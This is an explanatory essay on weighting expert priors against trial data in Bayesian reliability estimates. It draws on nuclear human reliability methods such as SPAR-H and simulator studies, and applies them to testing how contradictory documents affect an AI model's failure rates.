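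Ten questions give only limited evidence about which experts to trust. An expert whose 90% ranges contain the truth 90% of the time has a 74% chance of getting at least nine of the ten right, and one whose ranges contain it only 80% of the time still has a 38% chance. The weights therefore partly reflect luck. Ren and colleagues recount a long dispute over whether performance-based weights beat equal weights. Critics argue that any gain doesn't justify the extra cost. Cooke and others have since compared the two on data from many past studies and found that performance-based weights do better.

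The Delft team compared its multipliers with those in 12 existing methods and studies. The last column of the table shows how much the top of the scale differs between these sources.

| Factor | Median multiplier at its worst | 90% range | Highest multiplier in other sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness for duty | 26 | 2.7 to 50 | 1.8 to 10 |
| Organizational characteristics | 24 | 1.4 to 90 | 1.2 to 2 |
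| Complexity | 14 | 1.0 to 72 | 5 to 50 |
| Professional competence | 8.3 | 1.4 to 233 | 2 to 50 |
| Working conditions | 4.7 | 1.4 to 86 | 1.2 to 10 |

(The last column leaves out settings that some methods treat as certain failure.) The similarities that Ren and colleagues cite in support of their results are weak evidence, since most of the older multipliers are also expert judgments, and SPAR-H's multipliers have since had mixed results against simulator data. The ranges are also very wide. A normal prior as wide as the range for complexity would have a standard deviation of 1.3, compared with 0.5 in the worked case.

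### Separating disagreement from real variation

Suppose four experts give multipliers of 2, 3, 6 and 10, which have a geometric mean of 4.4. If they are making different errors about one true value, 4.4 is a fair estimate of it, give or take a factor of 1.8, and asking more experts would narrow that range. If they are picturing different models that respond differently, the effect on model E could easily differ from 4.4 by a factor of 3.7, and asking more experts would help little.

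Podofillini and Dang (2013), in *A Bayesian approach to treat expert-elicited probabilities in human reliability analysis*, built a model that separates these two kinds of variation in the final distribution. Separating them generally requires each expert to judge several situations. An expert who gives higher figures than the others in every situation is probably biased, while a situation that gets high figures from every expert is probably worse than the others.

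This comparison can't reveal an error that all the experts share. The analyst needs some true values to detect one. Perälä, Vanhatalo and Chrysafi (2020), in *Calibrating Expert Assessments Using Hierarchical Gaussian Process Models*, estimate each expert's bias and let it vary with the size of the true value, since an expert may overstate small effects and understate large ones. Correcting for the bias improved the estimates.

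Data from simulators where crews of reactor operators rehearse emergencies can provide such a check. *A Bayesian model to treat within-category and crew-to-crew variability* (Greco, Podofillini and Dang, 2021) models how error rates differ between crews and between situations in the same category. Greco, Podofillini and Dang (2023) then combined simulator data with expert estimates in a two-stage Bayesian model, which gives both an error probability and a distribution of how that probability varies. They verified the model on artificial data, applied it to human failure events from the literature and examined how biased experts would change the results. *Bayesian modeling of expert elicitation in human reliability analysis* (2025) addresses the theory of such models for tasks with scarce data.

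Two-stage analyses in nuclear safety usually start with an estimate for a population of plants and then update it with one plant's own record. The company can do the same with AI models. In the first stage, it combines the expert prior with the results for models A to D, weighting each by the inverse of its variance. If τ is 0.5, the prior's weight is 4 and the four models' combined weight is 7.34.

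(4 × 1.61 + 7.34 × 0.86) / (4 + 7.34) = 1.12

The average odds ratio rises from 2.37 to 3.1. In the second stage, the company updates the prior with model E's own trials. If E fails 6 of 200 trials on consistent documents and 14 of 200 on contradictory ones, its estimated odds ratio is 2.7 with the expert prior and 2.4 without it. The expert's judgment makes the estimate 30% higher before the company tests E and 12% higher once the trials are included.

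### Counting the same evidence twice

Experts often learn from the same sources. If five experts have all read one widely shared report about contradictory documents, their agreement partly repeats that report. When the errors of k experts have a correlation of ρ, their average is worth

k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

independent experts. Five experts with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.7, and even a thousand would be worth only 2. *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023) deals with this by grouping experts by background or by the reasons they give, and assuming stronger correlations within groups than between them. The analyst therefore has to record each expert's reasons along with the numbers.

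Language models are an extreme case of correlated errors. Zou and Liu found that errors in the models' priors had correlations of 0.92 to 0.99 across repeated answers, reworded prompts, and models made by Anthropic and Google. At a correlation of 0.95, 20 answers carry about as much information as 1.05 independent ones, and in their tests the average of 20 was no more accurate than a single answer. Multiplying such priors together is dangerous because each one narrows the combined range around the error they share.

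Giving one model several expert roles adds little diversity. In Lorenz and Fritz's ransomware panels, different roles played by the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points in the first round, compared with 4.8 for the same role played by different models. After the panelists had read a summary of each other's arguments, the gap between roles fell to 0.5 points, while the gap between models was still 4.4.

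Another kind of double counting happens when an expert has already seen the trials. Suppose an expert has read the results for models A to D and repeats them as a prior of Normal(0.86, 0.37). Updating this prior with the same trials leaves the estimate at 2.37 but narrows its 90% interval from 1.3–4.3 to 1.5–3.6, because the analysis counts the same evidence twice.

Subtracting the trials' weight from the expert's works only if the expert combined the trials with earlier knowledge exactly as Bayes' rule requires, which people rarely do. For example, an expert who has seen the trials and gives a standard deviation of 0.5 has a weight of 4. Subtracting the trials' 7.34 leaves −3.34, but a weight can't be negative.

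It is much easier to avoid counting the same results twice if the analyst elicits the prior and dates the record before anyone runs the trials. If that is no longer possible, the analyst should ask each expert which results they have seen and count those trials either through the expert's judgment or through the data, but not both. Experts may not remember where an impression came from, so it is safer to choose people outside the team that ran the trials.

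A language model can't have seen results from after its training cutoff unless it can search the web. Zou and Liu used this to test a Google model on New York house sales from May and June 2026, after its cutoff. Lorenz and Fritz's estimates for Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, are less certain because an early version was public before the cutoffs of their two main models.

### How well calibrated experts and language models are

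An overconfident expert gets too much weight. If an expert's 90% ranges contain the truth only half the time, and the errors are roughly bell-shaped, the standard deviation should be 2.4 times what the expert's answers imply, which reduces the weight to about a sixth.

Nobody can yet directly measure experts' overconfidence about AI risks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that there are no resolved forecasts of artificial general intelligence to score, and that forecasters who are well calibrated on short-term questions may not be on long-term ones. Murray and colleagues had no true values either, so they checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guess was far from the group's average. The correlation averaged 0.38 and varied from 0.08 to 0.8, so some experts hardly adjusted their ranges. In an earlier study led by Murray, two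 panels of security experts answered the same questions about AI-assisted malware. Their answers differed by 16.6 percentage points on average, a difference that a prior from either panel alone would have hidden.

Condition effects are easier to check, because a company can run the trials within days. It can also check estimates from language models, which are much cheaper to consult than human experts. Lorenz and Fritz tested language models on a problem close to the company's. They hid one AI agent's success rate on a security benchmark and asked a panel of models to estimate it from the other agents' results and descriptions. Across three benchmarks, the two leading models' estimates correlated with the true rates at 0.91 to 0.98 and missed by 4.5 to 6.1 points on average, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the other agents' average. The panels did worst on agents that outperformed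 every agent they had been shown, and a newly released model E could be in that position. The test also covered only success rates, which are easier to predict than the effect of a condition.

The panelists' ranges were much worse than their estimates and contained the truth only 39% to 80% of the time. Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, asked eleven language models for 95% intervals on 400 questions about health, personality and jobs. The intervals contained the truth 9% to 44% of the time. If the errors were bell-shaped, the intervals would have to be 3 to 17 times as wide to contain it 95% of the time. Larger models gave better estimates, but more reasoning effort did not consistently help. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), a test on prediction-market questions, Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score (an average squared error,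 where lower is better) of 0.227. Skilled human forecasters typically score 0.15 to 0.20 and are much better calibrated. Newer models may do better, but an analyst should test the one in use before trusting its ranges.

Overconfident priors can make an analysis worse than using no prior information. In *Using Large Language Models to Suggest Informative Prior Distributions in Bayesian Statistics* (2025), the more confident priors from language models were often worse than vague ones. Zou and Liu used a language model's best guesses as priors for 18 regression problems with 20 observations each, and compared them with the best standard prior that assumes no effect. The guesses reduced prediction error on six problems, by 1.7% to 7.4%, and increased it on four, by 8.8% to 57%. In a separate test on three physics and economics formulas, the model got the signs right but not the sizes. An analyst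 might therefore trust a language model's prediction that contradictory documents increase errors, but not its estimate that they multiply the odds of an error by five.

In one of Zou and Liu's tests, using the data rather than the model to choose the prior's width reduced the harm from a badly wrong guess to about a quarter of its original size. A mixture of the model's prior and a vague one, weighted by how well each predicted the data, was even safer. How far to widen a prior by hand also depends on how much the trials cost.

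Hobor and colleagues corrected the intervals with conformal prediction, which rescales them using questions with known answers. They divided the model's error on each of these questions by the width of its interval, and took roughly the 95th percentile of the ratios. The new interval extends that multiple of the old width on either side of the estimate. Coverage rose close to 95% in most cases.

The same method would work for estimates of condition effects, whether they come from human experts or language models. A 90% interval requires at least nine effects that testers have measured precisely, because with fewer, no ratio is large enough to serve as the 90% limit. Those effects should be unpublished. They should also resemble the one in question, since a correction learned from the effect of prompt length may not work for the effect of contradictory documents.

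## How nuclear human reliability analysis updated expert multipliers with simulator data

Nuclear engineers have worked on the company's problem for decades. Their methods for predicting how often reactor crews make mistakes use multipliers that experts chose, and trained crews fail so rarely that there was little data to test those multipliers. Over roughly the past decade, several teams have used Bayes' rule to combine the multipliers with records from full-scale training simulators. The teams updated different quantities, and that choice determines how much a failure in one situation changes the estimates for others.

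### How SPAR-H calculates an error probability

SPAR-H starts from a nominal human error probability (HEP), the chance of an error when nothing makes the task unusually easy or hard. The nominal HEP is 0.01 for diagnosis (working out what is wrong) and 0.001 for action (such as operating a switch). The analyst then rates eight performance shaping factors, and each rating has a multiplier. Groth, Smith and colleagues (2014), in *A Bayesian method for using simulator data to enhance human error probabilities*, list these multipliers for action tasks:

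| Factor | Ratings and multipliers |
|---|---|
| Available time | expansive 0.01, extra 0.1, nominal 1, barely adequate 10, inadequate: certain failure |
| Stress | nominal 1, high 2, extreme 5 |
| Complexity | nominal 1, moderate 2, high 5 |
| Experience and training | high 0.5, nominal 1, low 3 |
| Procedures | nominal 1, available but poor 5, incomplete 20, not available 50 |
| Ergonomics and interface | good 0.5, nominal 1, poor 10, missing or misleading 50 |
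| Fitness for duty | nominal 1, degraded 5, unfit: certain failure |
| Work processes | good 0.5, nominal 1, poor 5 |

Diagnosis tasks have the same factors but some different multipliers. Low experience, for example, counts as 10 instead of 3.

When fewer than three factors are adverse (rated above 1), the HEP is the nominal value times the product of the eight multipliers. Suppose a crew has extra time (0.1) for a moderately complex action (2) with poor procedures (5). The HEP is 0.001 × 0.1 × 2 × 5 = 0.001, so the extra time exactly offsets the other two factors.

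The plain product can exceed 1. A crew with no procedures and misleading instruments would have an HEP of 0.001 × 50 × 50 = 2.5, which is impossible. For three or more adverse factors, SPAR-H therefore has an adjusted formula, where N is the nominal HEP and S is the product of the multipliers:

HEP = N × S / (N × (S − 1) + 1)

This formula looks arbitrary, but it has a simple meaning. The probability of success is 1 − HEP, which works out as (1 − N) / (N × (S − 1) + 1). Dividing the HEP by it gives the odds of an error:

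HEP / (1 − HEP) = S × N / (1 − N)

The adjusted formula multiplies the nominal odds by S. Each SPAR-H multiplier is therefore an odds ratio, and its logarithm is a condition effect on the scale of the hierarchical model. Poor procedures have a multiplier of 5, so a prior for their effect would be centered at ln 5 = 1.61, which happens to be the center of the expert prior in the previous section.

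Under the plain product, a multiplier is a ratio of probabilities rather than odds. The difference matters for AI components because they often fail more than 1% of the time. A multiplier of 5 raises a 5% failure rate to 25% under the plain product and to 21% under the odds formula. Switching between the formulas can also lower the HEP when conditions get worse. For example, adding high stress to the crew with no procedures and misleading instruments reduces it from an impossible 2.5 to 0.83. An analyst who borrows these multipliers should use the odds formula throughout.

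Some of the multipliers rest on more evidence than others. *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers* (Boring and Blackman, 2007) traces most of the original 1995 multipliers to tables in THERP, an older handbook of human error rates. Where THERP had no suitable entry, SPAR-H's developers used their judgment. For example, they gave poor crew dynamics a multiplier of 10 because they thought it resembled poor training or missing procedures. In THERP, performance is twice as bad without procedures, but SPAR-H's multiplier for missing procedures was 10 in 1995 and is now 50. The multipliers below 1, for favorable circumstances, have no direct link to data. Boring and Blackman also warn that the factors may not act independently and that their effects may not multiply. SPAR-H gives a single number for each multiplier, so an analyst who turns one into a prior has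 to decide how wide the prior should be.

### Updating one combination of factors at a time

Groth and colleagues updated whole combinations of SPAR-H factor ratings. Their data came from the Halden Reactor Project, a Norwegian research program that put four crews through four simulated accidents at a US plant's training simulator in 2010. One crew missed one accident because the simulator failed, which left 15 runs. Groth's team rated the eight SPAR-H factors for each run, and the runs fell into four combinations. The team assumed that crews respond to the same factors in the same way in a simulator and in a real emergency.

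For each combination they used a constrained noninformative prior, which has the method's own HEP as its mean and otherwise contains as little information as possible. A beta distribution with a first parameter of 0.5 approximates this prior, and the mean determines the second parameter. The combination of extra time, moderate complexity and poor procedures has an HEP of 0.001, so its prior is Beta(0.5, 499.5). All four crews in this situation succeeded.

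Beta(0.5, 499.5) + 0 failures and 4 successes → Beta(0.5, 503.5)

The average moves from 0.001 to 0.00099. Groth and colleagues treat this as a sign that the data agree with SPAR-H, but the sign is very weak, because four crews would all succeed about one time in four even if the true error rate were 30%.

If one of the four crews had failed, the posterior would have been Beta(1.5, 502.5), with an average of 0.003. This would have tripled the estimate, because the prior contains half a failure and the data would have added a whole one. If 10,000 crews had gone through the accident without a failure, the average would have fallen to 0.000048, about a twentieth of SPAR-H's value, and the prior would hardly have mattered. An AI developer can run 10,000 short trials in a day, though no simulator program will run that many crews.

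The combination of barely adequate time, high stress, moderate complexity and poor procedures was much harder. Its multipliers have a product of 200, and the adjusted formula gives an HEP of 0.167, while one crew in four failed.

Beta(0.5, 2.4975) + 1 failure and 3 successes → Beta(1.5, 5.4975)

The average rises from 0.167 to 0.214 if failure means not isolating a leaking steam generator before a relief valve opens. The experimenters had also set a 40-minute limit, which three of the four crews exceeded. Counting those three as failures gives Beta(3.5, 3.4975), with an average of 0.5. Changing the definition of failure therefore moved the estimate far more than the first update did.

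The weight of these priors depends only on the HEP, not on how much anyone knows about the situation. The prior counts as much as 3 trials in the hard combination, 500 in the easier one, and 5,000 in a routine accident where SPAR-H's HEP is 0.0001, even though SPAR-H doesn't have better evidence about routine accidents than about hard ones.

The extreme case is inadequate time, where SPAR-H treats failure as certain. Groth and colleagues represented this with a Beta(50000, 0.5) prior, and all four crews failed. The prior was so strong that the average HEP would still have been 0.9999 if all four had succeeded. The agreement is also weaker evidence because the Halden report included the outcomes along with the descriptions of the runs, and a rater who knows that every crew ran out of time may be quicker to rate the time as inadequate.

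Groth and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness: the prior has light tails. Beta(0.5, 499.5) puts only about a 0.1% chance on an HEP above 1%, so a few runs can't move the estimate that far. If the prior were instead lognormal (a bell curve on the log scale), with the same average and an error factor of 10 (the 95th percentile is 10 times the median), one failure in four runs would raise the average to 0.0064 instead of 0.003. Neither prior is obviously right, and the choice matters most when a supposedly rare failure occurs early in testing.

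Updating combinations has a more basic limitation, because a result for one combination has no effect on the others. The Halden runs covered four of SPAR-H's 19,440 combinations. The approach is practical when only a few situations need assessing. For example, *Human reliability analysis studies from simulator experiments using Bayesian inference* (2023) updates HEPs for a set of postulated accidents in a new type of reactor at the design stage.

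Larger databases don't solve the problem. Kim, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *SACADA and HuREX part 2*, describe SACADA, a US system for recording simulator training, in which the number of possible combinations ranges from 60,000 to 3 million depending on the kind of mental task. They report three ways of dealing with this:

- Some analysts start from the exact combination and gradually relax the ratings, using expert judgment, until there are enough records. One rule is never to merge the worst rating of a factor with a milder one.
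- Others merge two combinations if their estimated error rates have similar averages and the interval for one mostly covers the interval for the other. This can merge too readily, since a combination with little data has a wide interval that covers nearly anything.
- A third group gives every combination its own prior and chooses a "prior experience", the number of trials that the prior counts for.

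The last of these is the same as the beta update, with the prior experience equal to the sum of the two beta parameters. Kim and Chang give 0.001 as an example of a very small prior experience. With that value, one failure in four runs would raise an HEP of 0.001 to 0.25, compared with 0.003 under Groth's prior. The same expert estimate and data can therefore give results that differ by a factor of more than 80.

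### Putting the priors on the multipliers

The alternative is to update the multipliers themselves, so that every run with poor procedures provides evidence about the effect of poor procedures. Kim, Jung and Park (2018) did this in *Estimating PSF Effects using Logistic Regression (LR) and Bayesian Inference of LR*, using 223 records of simulator training in Korea that covered 14 scenarios. Each record contains many separate tasks, and Kim, Park and colleagues (2018) reported a total of more than 10,000 data points in *Estimating the quantitative relation between PSFs and HEPs from full-scope simulator data*.

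Logistic regression has the same form as the second line of the hierarchical model, with a coefficient for each circumstance. The exponential of a coefficient is an odds multiplier, as in SPAR-H's adjusted formula, but estimated from data. Kim, Jung and Park fitted the regression by maximum likelihood, which uses the data alone, and then with several priors. One prior was centered on SPAR-H's multipliers, another on those of CREAM (a similar method from Europe), and another on no effect. All three had a standard deviation of 1 on the log scale.

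| Circumstance and type of error | Data alone | SPAR-H prior | CREAM prior | No-effect prior | SPAR-H's own value | CREAM's own value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training experience; omissions in planning | 45.4 | 30.5 | 25.3 | 15.7 | 10 | 5 |
| Contingency step in procedure; wrong plans | 36.7 | 34.9 | 32.2 | 24.2 | 5 | 2 |
| Confusing statement; wrong information | 12.4 | 10.1 | 8.1 | 4.4 | 5 | 2 |
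| Confusing statement; wrong actions | 6.5 | 5.6 | 3.6 | 1.7 | 5 | 2 |
| Continuous step; omissions in planning | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 4.4 | 5 | 5 |

A standard deviation of 1 on the log scale means that the prior puts 95% of its probability within a factor of 7.1 of its center. The SPAR-H prior for the effect of lacking training experience therefore runs from 1.4 to 71. That range includes both slight and very large effects, although Kim, Jung and Park call such priors highly informative. The estimate of 45.4 is only 1.5 standard deviations above the prior's center.

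The data alone give a multiplier of 45.4, the SPAR-H prior is centered on 10, and combining them gives 30.5. The logarithms of these numbers are 3.82, 2.30 and 3.42, so the prior pulled the estimate about a quarter of the way from the data toward its center. The CREAM prior pulled it by a similar fraction toward a lower center. If the likelihood is roughly bell-shaped, the data therefore have almost three times the weight of either prior, which corresponds to a standard error of about 0.6 on the log scale. With a prior standard deviation of 0.5, as in the previous section, the SPAR-H estimate would have been about 19 instead of 30.5.

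The width matters just as much for the company. The expert's multiplier of 5 raised the average odds ratio for contradictory documents from 2.37 to 3.1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, but would raise it only to 2.6 with a standard deviation of 1.

Kim, Jung and Park conclude that training may affect reliability more than people expected. Their estimate stays above SPAR-H's 10 under every prior they tried, which supports this conclusion. But the data come from training records, not an experiment, so crews without training experience may have differed in other ways. The researchers list correlated predictors, missing values, small samples and unmeasured causes as weaknesses. They also started from 26 candidate variables and estimated multipliers for the significant ones. A variable is more likely to reach significance when chance has exaggerated its effect, so the estimates from data alone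 are probably too high on average. Pulling them toward an expert's value corrects some of this bias.

The prior centered on no effect may also have inflated the baseline error rate. In the SPAR-H and CREAM analyses, the baseline had a separate, very broad prior. Kim, Jung and Park mention no such exception for the no-effect prior, so it seems to have covered the baseline too. A log odds of zero is an error rate of 50%, so this prior would pull the baseline toward 50%. That would explain why the nominal HEP rose from 0.0016 to 0.0034 in one of the analyses and from 0.0018 to 0.0055 in another. With a higher baseline, smaller multipliers can fit the same error rates, which would account for part of the multipliers' shrinkage. An analyst who uses shrinkage priors on condition effects should check that the software doesn't apply them to the baseline.

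Matching the recorded circumstances to the expert factors added more uncertainty. A contingency step tells the crew what to do if the expected response doesn't occur. The researchers matched it to high complexity in SPAR-H but to low experience in CREAM. The experts had never considered contingency steps, so both priors are guesses about which existing opinion comes closest. An analyst who borrows a multiplier for "poor inputs" as a prior for contradictory documents would make the same kind of guess.

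### When a failure in one scenario changes the estimate for another

Takeda and Kitada (2024), in *Bayesian Inference Based on Monte Carlo Technique for Multiplier of Performance Shaping*, updated the multipliers with the Halden runs that Groth and colleagues had used. They gave each multiplier a lognormal prior with its mean at the SPAR-H value and a standard deviation of half that, or about 0.47 on the log scale. They fixed the multipliers for nominal ratings at 1. They left out the accident with inadequate time because SPAR-H sets the HEP for that accident to 1 regardless of the other factors.

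Their data included no failures in four runs of scenario 1A, the easier combination above, and one failure in four runs of scenario 1C, the harder one. The table compares the two ways of updating. Its last column uses one of the two algorithms that Takeda and Kitada ran, and the other algorithm gives nearly the same results.

| Scenario | Failures | SPAR-H's HEP | After updating the combination | After updating the multipliers |
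|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A: extra time, moderate complexity, poor procedures | 0 of 4 | 0.00100 | 0.00099 | 0.00113 |
| 1C: barely adequate time, high stress, moderate complexity, poor procedures | 1 of 4 | 0.167 | 0.214 | 0.204 |

The human error probability (HEP) of 1C rose by 22.6% and that of 1A by 13.1%, although no crew failed in 1A. SPAR-H predicted 0.67 failures in the four runs of 1C, and there was one. Four multipliers apply in 1C, and the data don't show which of them caused the excess. All four have the same relative uncertainty, so the update raises each by 6% or 7%. Two of them, for moderate complexity and poor procedures, also apply in 1A, so its HEP rises by about 13% (1.065 × 1.062 = 1.13). The four runs of 1A without a failure barely lower the estimate, because SPAR-H had already predicted almost no failures there.

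The method is meant to produce this spillover, because if poor procedures are worse than the experts thought, they should be worse in every scenario that has them. But the spillover is misleading when the scenarios don't share the factor that caused the failure. For example, if the crew in 1C failed because it ran out of time, the failure would not be evidence about the crews in 1A, which had extra time. Their HEP would still rise by 13%.

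The priors alone determine how the increase is split among the multipliers, with each multiplier's share on the log scale roughly proportional to its prior variance. If the prior for barely adequate time were twice as wide as the others, that multiplier would take four sevenths of the increase instead of a quarter, and the share that reaches 1A would fall from a half to two sevenths. There is some reason to widen it, because Takeda and Kitada cite an earlier comparison with experimental data in which SPAR-H's stress multipliers looked about right relative to each other, while those for available time were far off. They gave all the multipliers the same relative width because they believe there is too little research to set the widths individually.

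Spillover also misleads when factors interact. Poor procedures may harm a crew in a hurry much more than a crew with plenty of time. SPAR-H has no interaction term, so the model attributes the joint effect to the separate factors and carries it over to scenarios with only one of them. A third problem arises when the same rating covers different conditions, for example if the poor procedures in 1C were much worse than those in 1A.

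AI testers can easily create the same problem. Suppose a company tests a model only on inputs that are both long and contradictory, and it fails more often than expected. The update would raise both multipliers, so the predicted failure rate for short contradictory inputs would rise even though the company never tested any. Testers can fix this by also running some trials with each condition alone. They can then estimate each condition's effect separately and use the joint trials to detect any interaction.

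The updated multipliers also have to be used together, with their correlations. After the update, the four multipliers in 1C had correlations of about −0.08, because if one of them is higher than expected, the others need not be. Takeda and Kitada calculate that the standard deviation of 1C's HEP falls from 0.137 to 0.121. An analyst who recorded only each multiplier's average and standard deviation, and then treated the multipliers as independent, would get 0.139 and see no reduction.

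A single failure changes a multiplier very little. In one test calculation, SPAR-H predicted an HEP of 0.005 for an action under extreme stress, and the invented data had 1 failure in 100 trials, twice the predicted rate. The multiplier for extreme stress rose only from 5 to 5.46, with a 90% interval from 2.4 to 10.3.

Takeda and Kitada object to the regression approach, arguing that an HEP is not in general a simple product and can never exceed 1. The objection is fair if the coefficients are read as multipliers on the probability. On the odds scale, though, the regression never gives a probability above 1, and it matches the formula that SPAR-H uses for 1C. Takeda and Kitada's method has the advantage of working with any formula for the HEP.

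### Differences between crews and between scenarios

All the updates so far assume that a given set of ratings has one true error probability. Greco and colleagues drop this assumption in their 2021 paper. Their example is the rating "conflicting information", which covers a water-level indicator that is stuck low, one that reads zero and one that is slightly off. These are different problems for a crew, and some crews communicate better than others. Contradictory documents vary in the same way, from two dates that differ by a day to two policies that can't both be true.

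Their model adds layers between the rating and the outcome. Each concrete version of the task has its own log error probability, drawn from a bell curve for the rating. Each crew's log error probability is then drawn from a bell curve centered on the task version's value, and the crew fails with the corresponding probability. In their application, each crew attempts each task only once, so the model can't separate variation between task versions from variation between crews and estimates a single combined spread.

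Greco and colleagues tested the model on simulated data, where they knew the true values. They measured the spread of the HEPs by the error factor, the square root of the ratio of the 95th percentile to the 5th. In the main test, the true median HEP was 0.05 and the true error factor was 2, so 90% of the HEPs lay between 0.025 and 0.10. They compared the layered model with the usual approach, which combines all the runs and estimates one probability.

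| Simulated observations | Error factor, lumped | Error factor, layered |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.6 | 6.4 |
| 500 | 1.4 | 4.5 |
| 1,000 | 1.2 | 3.6 |

Both approaches estimated the average HEP well. But the lumped interval describes only the uncertainty about the average, like the interval for μ in the running example, so it was too narrow, and more data narrowed it further. Greco and colleagues say that neither reading of the HEP is wrong in itself. The average is suitable for comparing one set of ratings with another, but a plant that needs its own HEP has to allow for the spread.

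The layered model instead overestimates the spread. With 200 observations, its error factor of 6.4 is more than three times the true one, and its 90% range runs from 0.003 to 0.14. This is mostly because the data contain very little information about the spread. If each crew attempts each task once, a mixture of strong and weak crews fails exactly as often overall as identical crews of average skill. AI testers can get more information by running the same model on the same item many times, at little cost, and seeing which items it fails consistently.

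The difference between the lumped and layered results matters when a plant adds its own data. Suppose ten crews at one plant attempt the task and two fail. Starting from the lumped result for 200 observations, the estimated HEP rises from 0.055 to about 0.06. Starting from the layered result, it rises from 0.052 to 0.093, which is closer to the plant's own failure rate of 0.20. If no crew fails, the lumped estimate barely moves and the layered one falls to 0.038. A company that used lumped results from other models as its prior for model E would likewise give E's own trials too little weight.

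The layered model needs either a lot of data or a good prior. With vague priors, it took about 300 observations to bring the error factor down to around 5 when the true median was 0.05. When the true median was 0.005, the error factor was still 6.1 after 1,000 observations. A good prior on both the average and the spread cut the number needed for a median of 0.05 to about 50. With about 50 observations and a true average of 0.055, the model's estimate averaged 0.042 when the prior's median was ten times too low and 0.083 when it was ten times too high.

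Such a bias can be detected because it makes the estimate move far from the prior. When the prior was ten times too low, the posterior median was typically 3.5 to 9 times the prior median. With a sound prior, it typically stayed within about 40% of the prior median. A large jump shows only that the prior was wrong, so the analyst still needs more data to find the right value.

Greco and colleagues also refitted the Halden data. For the hard combination with three failures out of four, the layered model's error factor was 3.7 times that of the lumped model. For the combinations with no failures, the two models' error factors hardly differed because there was almost no evidence to inform either one. On a larger set of Korean data, the layered model's error factor for one common task was 2.8 times that of the lumped model.

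They assume that a crew's results on different tasks are independent, so a crew that does badly on one task is no more likely to do badly on the next. This assumption would fit AI models poorly. The crossed structure described earlier, with a deviation for each model and each task, removes it if the same models appear on several tasks.

### Ratings with almost no data

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has since developed IDHEAS-ECA, a method whose database comes mostly from simulators of conventional reactors. In *Quantifying and Reducing HRA Uncertainty in Advanced Reactors* (July 2026), Radziszewski and Sakurahara studied how uncertain the method's estimates might be for small, highly automated reactors, where there is hardly any data on some circumstances. They used a simplified version of the method and 21 rows of synthetic data, with fewer rows for the harsher ratings, as in the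 real database.

In this version, the effects of the factors add up instead of multiplying:

HEP = base HEP × (1 + (w₁ − 1) + (w₂ − 1))

Under IDHEAS-ECA's additive rule, two factors with weights of 5 multiply the human error probability by 9, compared with 25 under SPAR-H, which multiplies the weights. On the log-odds scale, the additive rule builds in a negative interaction between every pair of adverse factors. Using IDHEAS-ECA weights in a model that multiplies them would therefore overstate the risk when several conditions occur together.

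Radziszewski and Sakurahara gave the weights uniform priors from 1 to 5 and calculated the HEP for three cases. The ratio of the HEP's 95th percentile to its 5th was between 1.9 and 3.6. They estimate that this ratio can reach 5 to 10 when fewer than three rows of data support an important rating. They judge the range of 1.9 to 3.6 to be similar to the error factors of other inputs to reactor risk models. But Greco defines an error factor as the square root of this ratio, so their range corresponds to error factors of only 1.4 to 1.9.

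That is about as narrow as Greco's lumped results, probably because the simplified model also has no layer for differences between crews or between versions of a task. The uniform priors limit the results too, because a rating with no data keeps its prior, which allows no weight above 5. The Korean records alone suggested a multiplier of 45 for missing training. The true uncertainty for sparse ratings could easily be larger than 5 to 10. Radziszewski and Sakurahara describe their figures as preliminary and are now applying the approach to the full method and its real database.

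Their analysis also shows where new data would help most. For each parameter, they compared the distribution of the HEP with its distribution when that parameter is fixed at one value. The larger the difference, the more the parameter contributes to the uncertainty. In one case, nearly all the uncertainty came from a single weight with no data, so more trials on the other ratings would have barely reduced it. A developer with a long list of conditions could use the same calculation to choose which one to test next.

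## Setting the weight of expert priors against cheap trials

Groth and colleagues had at most four crews for each accident, so SPAR-H's figures dominated nearly all of their estimates. A company testing AI models can run enough trials to outweigh expert opinion. Suppose it runs 10,000 trials per arm on model E, which fails 5% of trials with consistent documents and 10% with contradictory ones. The trials give an odds ratio of 2.1, with a weight (one over the variance of the log odds ratio) of about 311. An expert opinion with a standard deviation of 0.5 on the same log scale has a weight of 4. The combined odds ratio is between about 2.1 and 2.2 whether the expert's best guess is 1 or 20.

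That answer is right for how E behaves in the test, but the company wants to know how E will behave with its own staff and documents. A tester may have edited all the test documents to contradict each other, while nobody planned the contradictions in the company's archive. Another 10,000 such trials would measure E's behavior in the test more precisely but add nothing about how it handles the archive.

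Narrowing the expert's prior gives it much more influence only when the data are sparse. With the four tested models and an expert best guess of 5, reducing the prior's standard deviation from 1 to 0.25 raises the average odds ratio from 2.6 to 4.0. But against the 10,000 trials on E, even the narrower prior gets only 5% of the weight.

### Adding a transfer spread

The statistical model needs a term for the difference between test and deployment:

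effect in deployment = effect in test + gap

gap ~ Normal(0, σ_T)

The transfer spread σ_T is the standard deviation of the gap between the log odds ratios in the test and in deployment. If σ_T is 0.7, the deployment odds ratio is within a factor of 3.2 of the test odds ratio 90% of the time.

Suppose the company estimates E's test effect from n trials per arm, with failure rates of 5% and 10%. The usual formula for the variance of a log odds ratio gives (1/0.05 + 1/0.95 + 1/0.10 + 1/0.90)/n, or 32.2/n. The gap has nothing to do with this trial noise, so the two variances add up:

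variance for deployment = 32.2/n + σ_T²

More test trials shrink only the first term of the variance. With a σ_T of 0.7, the second term stays at 0.49 however large n becomes. Deployment trials have no test-to-deployment gap, so their variance is 32.2/n, which reaches 0.49 at 66 trials per arm. Unlimited test trials therefore give about as much precision as 66 deployment trials per arm. A hundred test trials per arm give as much as 40 deployment trials, a thousand as much as 62, and ten thousand as much as 65.

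The cap rises as failures become rarer, because each trial then carries less information. At failure rates of 0.5% and 1%, it is about 620 trials per arm. In both cases the cap corresponds to roughly ten observed failures, which is easier to remember.

An expert prior is also equivalent to some number of trials, called its prior effective sample size, which is calculated the same way. The table uses the 5% and 10% failure rates.

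| Standard deviation (log scale) | 90% range, either way | Worth in deployment trials per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | factor of 1.5 | 515 |
| 0.5 | factor of 2.3 | 129 |
| 0.7 | factor of 3.2 | 66 |
| 1 | factor of 5.2 | 32 |
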